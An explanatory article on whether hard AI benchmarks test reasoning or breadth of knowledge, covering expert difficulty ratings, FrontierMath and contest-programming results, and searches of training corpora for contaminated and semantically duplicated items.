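# How to tell whether a hard benchmark tests reasoning or breadth of knowledge

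## What makes a question hard for a person and for a model

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. SciEval, a science benchmark, has 18,000 items, while RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning assignments, has seven. The scoring rule may only check a letter or number against an answer key. The result is usually a single percentage, which AI companies report when they announce a new system.

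The people who write a benchmark's questions usually already know the answers, so the benchmark is useful only to the extent that its score predicts how a system will do on similar tasks. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, treats this predictive power as necessary for a high score to mean anything, and argues that existing benchmarks rarely have it.

Most of the systems tested on these benchmarks today are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer gives it stretches of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. The training corpus, meaning all the text and other data used in training, includes a large share of the public web along with books, scientific papers and computer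 code. Developers then train the model further, often on problems with checkable answers, so that it learns to write out its working before it answers.

No person has read nearly that much. A mathematician may know one area of her subject thoroughly and the neighbouring areas by reputation, whereas a model has been trained on papers from all of them. This affects how to interpret a score, because many hard benchmarks use questions in the style of human examinations, which work on people partly because people know so little.

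### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many facts, results and methods a solver (a person or a model) already knows. Depth is how many steps the solver must find for itself, given that knowledge.

Some items test almost nothing but breadth of knowledge. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give an example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. The item describes the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, and offers four names for it. The right choice is "appeal to ignorance". Anyone who knows the term can answer at once. A shrewd guesser might get there from the word "ignorance", but there is no real way to work out the answer without knowing the term, because the link between the description and the name is a convention.

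A sudoku is near the other end. Its rules fit into two sentences, extra reading helps little, and the solver has to make dozens of deductions, each of which depends on the last. Nwadike and colleagues treat this dependence as the mark of reasoning, which they define as a kind of search in which the solver chooses each step based on the previous one and cannot tell in advance how many steps it will need. A long calculation need not involve any such search. Dividing one forty-digit number by another takes many steps, but it has little depth for a person who has learned long division, because the procedure determines every step.

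Most tasks worth doing need both knowledge and reasoning. A doctor with a puzzling patient has to know the candidate diseases and then work out which test would tell two of them apart. But knowledge and reasoning are hard to measure separately because they trade off against each other, in that a solver doesn't need to work out what it already knows.

### The missing intermediate result

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought that in practice mathematics benchmarks mostly measure knowledge. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, he said that a benchmark might measure whether the solver understands the words, knows the existing results and techniques, can apply them, and can also reason and invent. He based his view on a comparison of how a person and a model work through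 the same problem.

A person starts out knowing very little of the literature. She works on an idea and finds that it would work if some intermediate statement were true, one she may never have seen. She then has to guess that something like it could be true, state it, and either prove it or find a proof. Litt thinks this part of the work takes the most reasoning. An outsider can't see it, because neither the question nor the final answer has to mention the intermediate statement.

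The intermediate statement is already available to a system that has absorbed the whole literature, because somebody published it decades ago. The system still has to connect the statement to the problem, but recognising that a known fact is useful takes much less reasoning than suspecting an unknown one and then establishing it. Most of the hidden reasoning is no longer needed, so the problem largely tests knowledge.

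If that is right, a score does not mean the same thing for a model as it does for a person. Among people, success on such problems correlates with mathematical expertise and success in research, because people can only do well by getting through the hidden part. Litt remarked that any person who matched the models' results on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher. The models with those results were not successful researchers at the time.

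The way people write hard questions makes this worse. Litt pointed out that busy mathematicians tend to submit problems they already know how to solve, so existing techniques are enough. Someone who writes a question outside her own field may find it hard when specialists there would find it routine, and a model has close to a specialist's knowledge in every field.

Litt also described his impression of how models behaved when they had to rely almost entirely on breadth of knowledge, though he admitted it was based on "vibes". Given a statement in algebraic geometry, a model would look for it or something close to it in the literature, then add perhaps one or two steps of its own. The same models made a more genuine attempt in combinatorics. He said a graduate student with the model's knowledge of algebraic geometry would have gone a good deal further. This is the right comparison because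 it holds knowledge fixed and varies only the reasoning, but it can't be tested because no such student exists.

The general worry predates Litt. Fodor notes that tasks that require intelligence from people, such as chess and television quiz games, have repeatedly turned out not to require it from machines. He also cites a result from GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. Experts in the relevant field scored twice as high as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as high on the hardest ones, yet language models did about equally well on both sets. Fodor suspects that the models were relying on superficial tricks. Litt's argument allows a more charitable explanation, that non-experts did worse on the hardest questions because they lacked specialist knowledge, which the models had for both sets. The figures do not show which explanation is correct, and they come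 from models of 2024 or earlier, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure any current system.

Litt's own estimate of what models could do was also soon out of date. In March 2025 he bet, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI tools would not be able to autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him in February 2026 as expecting to lose, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an eighty-year-old claim in discrete geometry. In September, Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems were now "autonomously resolving major open questions".

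This weakens one half of the argument. In January, the evidence that high scores meant something different in models was that the high-scoring models could not do research. That evidence is now mostly gone, so we can no longer infer from a model's enormous breadth of knowledge that its reasoning must be weak. The mechanism still holds, because a solver that already knows an intermediate result doesn't have to discover it, however good it is at discovery.

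Breadth also seems to have helped with the discoveries. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's full output in the unit distance case, credited its success to extreme patience and "familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery". The remark appears in an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, which Marcus reproduces in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. The model used this machinery to settle a question that nobody had settled, which takes more than recall. According to the summary of Li and Litt (2026) in *Daniel Litt*, a conversation from September, current models can combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions.

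### One item, two solvers

The depth of an item can vary a lot. For example, an item might ask for the remainder when 2<sup>100</sup> is divided by 101. An ordinary pocket calculator can't display 2<sup>100</sup> exactly, because it has 31 digits.

Suppose that Ana has only school methods. One way for her to get to the answer takes five discoveries.

1. She notices that only remainders matter. At any point in a multiplication she may replace a number by its remainder on division by 101 without affecting the final remainder.
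2. She tries a smaller prime, 7, and doubles each of the numbers from 1 to 6. The remainders on division by 7 are 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, the same six numbers in a different order. She guesses that doubling the numbers from 1 to 100 shuffles them in the same way when she divides by 101.
3. She proves the guess. If two different numbers *a* and *b* in the list had doubles with the same remainder, 101 would divide 2(*a* − *b*). It cannot, because 101 is a prime larger than 2 and larger than the gap between *a* and *b*. Nor does 101 divide any of the doubles, so the hundred remainders are the numbers from 1 to 100 in some order.
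4. She multiplies all hundred doubles together. The product is 2<sup>100</sup> × (1 × 2 × … × 100), and by the shuffle it leaves the same remainder as 1 × 2 × … × 100 alone.
5. She sees that she may cancel the common factor 1 × 2 × … × 100, because the prime 101 divides none of the numbers in it. So 2<sup>100</sup> leaves the same remainder as 1, which is 1.

Ben knows Fermat's little theorem: if *p* is a prime and does not divide *a*, then *a*<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*. He sees that 101 is prime and the exponent is 100, so he writes down 1.

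Ana's second step is a small example of Litt's hidden part. She had to suspect that there was a fact to prove before she could prove it, and she then proved a special case of the theorem that Ben had from a textbook. If *L* is a solver's library, meaning everything it already has, and *d*(*q*, *L*) is the number of steps it must find to answer question *q*, then on these routes *d* is 5 with Ana's library and 1 with Ben's. Adding a theorem to a library can shorten the shortest route to an answer but can never lengthen it. Depth therefore depends on the solver's library as well as the question, and a benchmark's makers who call an item deep have some library in mind, normally that of a well-trained person.

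A five-step solution can take far more than five times the effort of a one-step solution. If Ana faced ten plausible moves at each stage and only one of them was any good, a blind search would have to cover up to 10<sup>5</sup>, or 100,000, sequences of moves, compared with ten for a solver who needed a single step. The figure of ten is invented, and competent solvers do not search blindly, but this kind of growth is why long chains are hard to find. Choosing from a large library can also be hard. Ben had to pick one theorem out of everything he knew, but he had an obvious clue, a prime number and an exponent one less than it. In a research problem, the clue may be subtle and there may be many thousands of candidates, so picking the right one can be very difficult. Recognition still takes some reasoning, though Litt claimed that it takes much less than discovery.

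A third solver could use neither the theorem nor the shuffle and calculate the remainder directly. Dividing 2<sup>10</sup> by 101 leaves 14. Repeatedly squaring and reducing gives 95 for 2<sup>20</sup>, 36 for 2<sup>40</sup> and 84 for 2<sup>80</sup>. Multiplying the remainders for 2<sup>80</sup> and 2<sup>20</sup> gives 84 × 95 = 7,980, which leaves 1 for 2<sup>100</sup>. All three solvers give the same answer, so they get the same mark when graded against an answer key.

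### Four things a model may recall

Ben recalled a theorem. A model that answers "1" might have recalled something else, and whether anyone should object depends on what it was.

| What the model recalls | In the example | What it still has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item itself | The question, printed somewhere with its answer | Nothing | Contamination |
| An equivalent item | The same question in other words, or a solved exercise with 3<sup>100</sup> in place of 2<sup>100</sup> | Match the old solution to the new question | Contamination |
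| The method | How to handle remainders of large powers in general | Choose the method and carry it out | Ordinary expertise |
| A needed fact | Fermat's little theorem, or the fact that 101 is prime | See that the fact applies, and find any other steps | Ordinary expertise |

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or their equivalents, in the training corpus. It makes a score misleading because the items are meant to represent a much larger class of questions, and a model that has seen the answers may do well on the items but badly on the rest of the class. Equivalent items distort the score in a similar way even when they share almost no words with the originals. Researchers call such training examples semantic duplicates. Learning methods and facts from the corpus does not count as contamination, because they help with questions across the whole class, including those nobody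 has written yet, and examiners want candidates to know them.

There is no sharp line between an equivalent item and a method. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school word problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The next problem may still require reasoning from the first model but be closer to muscle memory for the second. The researchers count leaks of both test items and a benchmark's practice examples as contamination, and call the latter task contamination. This definition is broader than the table's, and there is a case for it, since enough drill can turn a reasoning test into pattern completion even if no test items have leaked. But students also drill to some degree when they work through a book of exercises. "Expertise" seems a fair word for the drilled skill if it carries over to other kinds of problems. If it is limited to one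 benchmark's format, the score overstates the model's ability, whether or not the cause is called contamination.

Developers and critics argue a good deal about leaked questions, but a benchmark without leaks does not necessarily test reasoning (see the lower half of the table). Fodor makes this point about FrontierMath, whose makers wrote new problems and kept them private to guard against contamination. They also described the problems as demanding creative insight. Fodor answers that this may well be true for people, but whether a language model needs the same insight to reach the same numerical answer is an open question. Even if every problem were new to a model, it could still solve most of them using methods and facts that people usually lack.

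### Skill and what it cost to acquire

François Chollet, an AI researcher, had drawn a more general conclusion in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to measuring machine intelligence by skill at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors and its experience. Priors are whatever is built into the system before it starts to learn, and experience is the data or practice it then gets. The definition also includes scope, which is the range of tasks under consideration, and generalisation difficulty, which is roughly how far the test situations differ from those the system has practised on.

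Chollet stated all this formally in the language of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Without its weights and averages, and for a given level of skill, his formula has the shape

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Chollet rates a system highly if it copes with unfamiliar situations after little preparation, and poorly if it reaches the same level of skill only because its builders gave it a great deal of knowledge at the start or a great deal of practice afterwards. ARC Prize, which runs benchmarks based on his ideas, repeats his point that unlimited priors or unlimited training data let developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalises.

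A raw score leaves out everything in that formula. If two systems each score 80 per cent on a benchmark, the first after a hundred practice problems and the second after ten million, the benchmark ranks them equally, but Chollet's measure ranks the first far higher. A third system that scores 60 per cent after a hundred problems ranks below the second on the benchmark, but may well be more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Determining which is more intelligent requires knowing what each system started with, what it trained on, and how far each test item was from the nearest thing in its training. Outsiders seldom know any of this about the leading language models, because the companies that build them do not publish the full training corpus.

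Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but grants that it is hard to deny as one sign of intelligence. A more practical objection is that someone who wants a conjecture settled has little reason to care how many papers the model was trained on. The unit distance result suggests that vast knowledge of the literature can help with problems that are new to everybody. Chollet's measure counts that knowledge against the model, which is perverse for a company choosing a research tool. But the measure is close to what someone needs if they are trying to forecast how a model will perform where the literature offers no help.

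Chollet's remedy was to build the ARC-AGI series, puzzles that require very little knowledge, so that having a lot of it would help less. A mathematics or science benchmark cannot remove that much knowledge and still test its subject, but its makers can judge how much knowledge each item requires.

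## Rating how much knowledge and how much invention each question needs

The most direct way to judge an item is to have subject experts rate how much knowledge and how much invention it requires. Researchers then check which ratings predict a model's failures. The model's score depends mostly on how much it knows if it fails mainly on items that need obscure knowledge, and more on its reasoning if it fails mainly on items that need a new idea.

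### How to run the test

1. Write separate scales for knowledge and invention, with a description of each level. On a knowledge scale from 1 to 5, a 1 might mean school mathematics and a 5 a result that only a few dozen specialists know.
2. Ask two experts to rate every item separately, before either of them sees how a model did on it.
3. Measure how far the two experts agree.
4. Run the model and calculate its success rate at each level of each scale.

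Measuring agreement takes some care, because two people who rated at random would still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two raters agree on 79 per cent of items where chance would give 50 per cent. Kappa is then 0.29 ÷ 0.50, or 0.58. If kappa is close to 0, the experts are not rating the same thing, and there is no point in going on to the model's results.

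Comparing success rates on inventive and routine problems can also mislead. Problems that need a clever idea often need little background knowledge, because the writer wanted the idea to be the hard part. A model might do equally well on both kinds because the lighter background offsets the extra invention. Researchers can rule this out by comparing items with the same knowledge rating but different invention ratings.

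### FrontierMath's ratings

FrontierMath is the most useful example, because the mathematicians who wrote its problems also rated them, and Epoch AI has published how those ratings relate to a model's results. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a set of new, unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. The problems in Tiers 1 to 3 run from roughly undergraduate to research level. Epoch later added fifty even harder problems as Tier 4.

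A computer can check every answer, such as a large integer or a symbolic expression. Reviewers tried to keep the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics below 1 per cent. Short answers make marking easy and objective, but a model that extrapolates a pattern from a few small cases gets the same credit as one that proves the result.

While building Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI asked authors to rate how much background knowledge, precise execution and creative problem solving their problems required, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Epoch's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* compares these ratings with the results of Deep Think, a 2025 Google model that uses a lot of computation on each question. Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch kept editorial control.

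Deep Think's success correlated at −0.22 with the background rating, −0.24 with precision and −0.09 with creativity. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means the model solved fewer of the problems with high ratings. Most other models Epoch had tested showed the same pattern, with a much weaker link to creativity than to background or precision. Epoch concluded that Deep Think had improved mainly because it knew more of the relevant mathematics and applied it more accurately.

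The model fails more often on problems that need background knowledge, even though it knows so much. The ratings suggest that in 2025 the limits of its knowledge affected the score more than any lack of creativity did.

The link to creativity may be weak because the models could invent what the problems required, or because they already knew a suitable technique and didn't need to invent one. Epoch favoured the second explanation, which is close to Litt's argument about missing intermediate results. Its example was a problem about a procedure called the stack-sorting map. A solver can recall a formula from a 2020 paper or derive it from scratch, and the rest is straightforward computation. An author might rate the problem 4 for creativity with the derivation in mind, or 1 with the paper in mind.

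The figures are also uncertain. They are good evidence that background and precision mattered, but much weaker evidence that they mattered more than creativity. Epoch gives a p-value of 0.07 for creativity, meaning that if there were no real link, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about 7 per cent of the time. That implies a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.19 to slightly above zero. If the margin for background is similar, its true correlation could be as weak as −0.12. Each author had their own sense of what a 4 for creativity meant, and Epoch attributed the lack of high correlations to the difficulty of standardising the concepts.

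Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) offers some indirect support for the importance of knowledge. Epoch pooled its past runs of many models and found 25 problems that only one group of runs had solved. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, solved 14 of them. Epoch thought that search had helped because some problems require the solver to adapt obscure knowledge. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because ChatGPT Agent differed from the other systems in other ways too. In a single run, it scored 27 per cent, slightly less than GPT-5 without search. Epoch also called it the only system in the pool with web search, although Epoch's report on Deep Think lists web search among that model's tools.

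### From 2 per cent to saturation

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, no model solved more than 2 per cent of its problems. By October 2025, the best score in a single run on Tiers 1 to 3 was 29 per cent, models had collectively solved 57 per cent of those problems, and Deep Think had set a record of 10 per cent on Tier 4. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of Tier 4. The model then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems.

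Errors in the benchmark may have distorted the 2025 finding. At the launch, second reviews of a sample had found errors in about one problem in twenty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, whose ratings Epoch had analysed, the update corrected 123 and removed 5. A wrong answer key turns a correct solution into a failure, so some of the failures in the 2025 analysis may have been correct solutions. If the errors fell evenly across the ratings, they probably made all three correlations look weaker than they were. But they may have been more common in problems with a heavy background, which fewer reviewers could check properly, and in that case they made background look more important than it was.

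Saturation also leaves the ratings with almost no failures to predict on Tier 4. A near-perfect score does not show whether the models learned the missing background or became better at inventing what they did not know. The most informative results would come from models that solved about half of the problems, rescored with the corrected answers. If creativity had become the best predictor of those models' failures, that would suggest that knowledge was no longer the main obstacle. Without such an analysis, the 2025 finding should not be applied to current models.

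### Programming problems that need an observation

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to competitive programming and got a different result. It covers 584 problems from leading contests, all from before 25 April 2025. Medallists from international olympiads labelled the problems by what made them hard, and settled disagreements through blind adjudication.

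A knowledge-heavy problem becomes much easier for a contestant who already knows the right theorem or has ready-made code. In one example, the contestant must find the fewest bits to flip so that one binary string appears inside another. Anyone who recognises this as a convolution and knows the fast Fourier transform has little left to do except write the program.

Logic-heavy problems require a long and careful derivation, but no single step is very surprising. Observation-heavy problems depend on noticing something. In Zheng and colleagues' example, two players take turns painting over red and blue cells, and the solver has to say who wins. A table of values for small boards repeats every 34 cells, and a contestant who spots the repetition can write the solution in about twenty lines.

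Zheng and colleagues rated each model on each topic using the Elo scale of Codeforces, a contest site, on which a contestant has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. Unlike the percentage of problems solved, these ratings adjust for differences in difficulty between topics. Problems about segment trees, a knowledge-heavy topic, had an average difficulty of 2,629, while ad hoc problems, which are observation-heavy, averaged 1,578.

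Most models had ratings below 1,500 on game theory, greedy, ad hoc and constructive problems, all of which the medallists classed as observation-heavy. The same models had considerably higher ratings on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy topics. Human contestants' ratings varied less across topics.

Letting a model reason at length before answering did not help much on observation-heavy problems either. DeepSeek's reasoning model beat its non-reasoning counterpart by nearly 1,400 points in combinatorics and about 700 on segment trees, but by very little in game theory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse in game theory with reasoning switched on. Repeated attempts helped more. When o4-mini had ten tries at each problem, three of the five topics that improved most were observation-heavy, probably because a solver can often guess the key fact without understanding why it is true.

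The need for an insight predicted failure here but hardly at all in FrontierMath. One likely reason is that contest problems draw on a constrained set of techniques, as Litt remarked in his interview with Epoch AI, so a solver who lacks the key observation can't easily replace it with a theorem from the research literature. The raters also differed, since FrontierMath's were judging problems they had written themselves. One weakness of the programming result is that Zheng and colleagues assigned each topic to a single category when they reported results, so a greedy problem counts as observation-heavy even if its difficulty lies elsewhere.

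The best model in the study, o4-mini-high, solved 83 per cent of the easy problems, 53 per cent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the score of zero does not show that current systems cannot solve hard contest problems.

### Labelling thousands of medical questions

Panels of medallists are expensive, so some researchers train a program to imitate expert labels. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a medical benchmark whose questions had already been labelled by experts as needing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. The model classed only 32.8 per cent of the questions in eleven biomedical benchmarks as reasoning-heavy.

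The labels were fairly reliable, though far from perfect. On 100 test questions, half of each type, the program matched the original labels 81 per cent of the time. A medical expert who labelled the same questions independently matched them 79 per cent of the time, which gives the kappa of 0.58 in the earlier calculation. A much cruder program that used only the number of words in a question matched them 72 per cent of the time. It is therefore unclear how much the better program had learned beyond length, although long questions often do need more reasoning.

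Errors of this size also make the headline figure uncertain. If the program mislabels 19 per cent of each type, as the test questions suggest, the true share of reasoning-heavy questions would be about 22 per cent. But Thapa and colleagues also had an expert check 100 questions from outside the original benchmark, half from each predicted type, and the expert disagreed with 15 per cent of the program's labels. If that rate applies to both predicted types, the true share would be about 38 per cent. The evidence supports no estimate more precise than between a fifth and two fifths.

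All the general-purpose models in the study did better on the knowledge-heavy questions than on the reasoning-heavy ones. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.0 per cent on the first set and 68.9 per cent on the second, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3 and 64.3 per cent. The gap could mean that the models were better at recall than at reasoning, or that the reasoning-heavy questions were harder for everyone. We can't tell which without doctors' scores on both sets.

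One of the reasoning-heavy examples also shows how much a question's label depends on who is answering it. A mechanic who has been repairing a tractor arrives sweating and short of breath, with narrowed pupils and wheezing in both lungs, and the question asks for the best treatment. A medical student may have to work through several possible diagnoses, while someone who has read about hundreds of pesticide poisonings may recognise the combination of symptoms at once.

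*MediQAl* (2025), which presents a French medical benchmark, reports a lower error rate for its automatic labels. A manual review of 858 questions found 72 wrong labels, or 8.4 per cent. However, checking an existing label is a weaker test than labelling the question blind, because a reviewer tends to accept a label that is merely defensible.

Labeling each question as either knowledge or reasoning also hides that many questions need both. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose rating each item on many demands instead. Their battery, ADeLe, has 18 scales for different kinds of knowledge and cognitive demand, each running from 0 to an open-ended 5+. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Researchers can plot a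 benchmark's demands to see whether a supposed test of reasoning mostly requires knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would succeed on items it had not attempted, including items from other benchmarks, and reported high accuracy. This is a better test of a rating system than a correlation on items already marked, because arbitrary ratings would not predict new results. But like simpler labels, the scales describe what a fully competent solver has to do, even though two competent solvers can solve the same item in very different ways, as Ana and Ben did with 2<sup>100</sup>.

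### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Another method, which doesn't rely on expert opinion, is to compare which questions are hard for people with which are hard for models. If breadth of knowledge makes some questions easier for models than for people, the two difficulty rankings should differ most in subjects that depend on knowledge.

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 mathematics questions to 35 models. They grouped the questions by difficulty on a scale designed for human competitions and found a Spearman correlation of −0.52 between difficulty level and the models' average accuracy. Spearman's measure compares rankings, so −1 would mean that accuracy fell at every step up in difficulty. The link was weaker for individual questions, where rated difficulty had a correlation of only 0.34 with the models' error rate. The question-level figure is the better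 guide to what a single rating can predict, because averaging over a whole level cancels out the oddities of its questions. The ratings were a substitute for human results, since language models appear to have assigned them using the human scale.

Real examination results are better evidence. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) compared 21 models with students on questions whose difficulty examiners had measured in field tests. For the United States Medical Licensing Examination, more than 300 medical students had attempted each question. The correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.13 on this examination, compared with 0.39 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4 per cent were answered correctly by more than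 90 per cent of the models. In SAT mathematics, the figure was 32.2 per cent.

The breadth explanation predicts this pattern, but part of it may have other causes. On about three quarters of the medical questions, over 90 per cent of the models got the right answer. The questions therefore varied little in how hard they were for the models, which limits the comparison with the students. Some of the models may also have seen the questions before.

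Epoch AI also had to separate background knowledge from reasoning when it wanted a human score for FrontierMath. People would do badly on a random selection of its problems partly because they lacked the background. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* explains that the organisers wanted to compare reasoning, so they chose problems that needed less background or suited the participants' expertise. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts competed in eight teams at MIT in 2025. They had four and a half hours and internet access for 23 problems, seven accessible to good undergraduates and sixteen matched to the experts' fields.

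The average team solved 19 per cent of the problems, and o4-mini-medium, a model of the time, solved 22 per cent. Between them, the teams solved 35 per cent, including every problem the model solved. No team had an expert in every advanced subject, so the average probably understates what a team with full expertise could do. On the eight problems that needed only undergraduate background, the model and the average team each solved about half. That sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that the model fell far behind people when its greater knowledge mattered less.

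The selection seems to have helped the model too. When Epoch AI reweighted the competition results to match the full benchmark's mix of tiers, the model's projected score was about 37 per cent, but it actually scored 19 per cent on the full benchmark. The chosen problems must have been easier for it than others in the same tiers, perhaps because they needed less background, though they may also have been easier in other ways.

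### New to the rater

The main weakness of expert ratings is that experts can only judge whether an idea is new to them. One FrontierMath contributor believed that a formula behind his problem had never appeared in the literature. Epoch AI reports that a model found the formula in slides he had written and forgotten.

Litt pointed out that authors also often submit problems they already know how to solve. Deep Think solved a Tier 4 problem by the mathematician Jonathan Novak, who said the model had used exactly the approach he had in mind. He described the problem as one of a fairly large class in random matrix theory that can all be solved by essentially the same argument. A specialist and a mathematician from another field could give the problem very different creativity ratings, and each rating would be accurate for solvers with the same background as the rater.

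Even a careful judgement of how much creativity a problem requires may not predict whether a particular model can solve it. Dan Romik, a mathematician who tested Deep Think for Epoch, had written a problem that he thought required creative leaps and original thinking. He was amazed when an older model, o3-mini, solved it, but Deep Think did not solve it when he tested it.

Raters should record their ratings before they see any results, because hindsight makes the ratings worse. Litt told Epoch AI that looking at the finished proof may be the best way to judge a problem's difficulty, but that this is dangerous when the proof comes from a model, because people can always decide afterwards that the problem wasn't that hard.

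Raters could also replace the creativity score with a count that others can check. For each problem, they could list the published results that a solution uses and count the steps those results don't cover. This count would estimate depth for a solver that knows the whole literature, which is much closer to a model's position than to a person's. A specialist and a thorough literature search would catch many of the forgotten slides. The count would need updating, since a new paper can turn an inventive step into a known one. It also wouldn't show whether a particular model had already seen the problem and its answer.

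## Checking whether the model has seen the questions

Experts rate an item on the assumption that the solver has not seen it before. To find out whether a model has, researchers can search its training corpus for the item, try to make the model recite it, or test the model on new items. A search is the only direct way to find reworded copies, but most companies keep their training corpora private. The other two checks require only access to the model.

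### Searching the training corpus

The simplest search looks for identical runs of text. A program cuts each benchmark item into overlapping sequences of, say, thirteen words and checks whether each one appears in the corpus. OpenAI used thirteen-word sequences for GPT-3 and fifty-character sequences for GPT-4. This takes little compute and catches copied items, but it misses rewordings. For example, someone could reword the earlier question about the remainder when 2<sup>100</sup> is divided by 101 to be about a clerk who doubles a single coin a hundred times, packs the coins into boxes of 101 and wants to know how many are left over. The solution is the same, but the two questions share no thirteen-word sequence.

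An embedding search compares meanings instead. A language model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two passages point in the same direction, and close to 0 when the lists are unrelated. But a high similarity may only mean that the passages share a topic, and two puzzles about packing coins can need quite different mathematics. Researchers therefore give the closest matches to another language model, which judges whether learning to solve one problem in a pair would be enough to solve the other.

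Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, applied this method to Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They embedded a random 1 per cent of the text from its main training run and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They searched this data for items from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (contest programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MuSR (questions about short stories such as murder mysteries).

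For each programming item, Spiesberger and colleagues took up to 100 close matches from each training dataset and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge every pair. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs that Flash had accepted. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76 per cent of the CodeForces items and for every MBPP item. They also found at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test set word for word in the data for one of Olmo's later training stages, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. They found nothing that resembled MuSR.

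Standard filters would have caught very few of the semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the published filters for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, added some common alternatives, and ran them all on the duplicate pairs they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces pairs or 0.3 per cent of the MBPP pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9 and 0.6 per cent. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it filtered out a benchmark even if it trained the model on equivalents of most of the questions.

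Spiesberger and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because they searched only part of the corpus and the judge missed some real duplicates. On 190 pairs they also labelled by hand, it missed 30 per cent of the CodeForces pairs in which one task contained the other. But false alarms could inflate the counts. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates, and an item with 100 candidate matches gives a judge 100 chances to make that mistake. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent after the second check would give three quarters of all items a spurious duplicate.

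This objection only slightly weakens the MBPP result, because about 40 per cent of the sampled MBPP pairs were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less reliable. Counting only the closest match for each problem leaves much less room for false alarms, and by that count 28.4 per cent of problems have a duplicate.

The definition of a duplicate is also broad, since it includes training examples that pose a more general task or supply the key insight. In one pair, the MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training example is code that does so. Any large collection of Python programs will contain something similar, and a programmer who had read it would not be cheating. Many of the MBPP matches therefore fall somewhere between showing the model an equivalent item and teaching it a method.

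### What duplicates do to a score

A duplicate in the corpus may or may not have affected the model's score. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR into two halves of 125 items and trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half. Its accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent on both halves. Rewritten stories raised accuracy as much as exact copies did.

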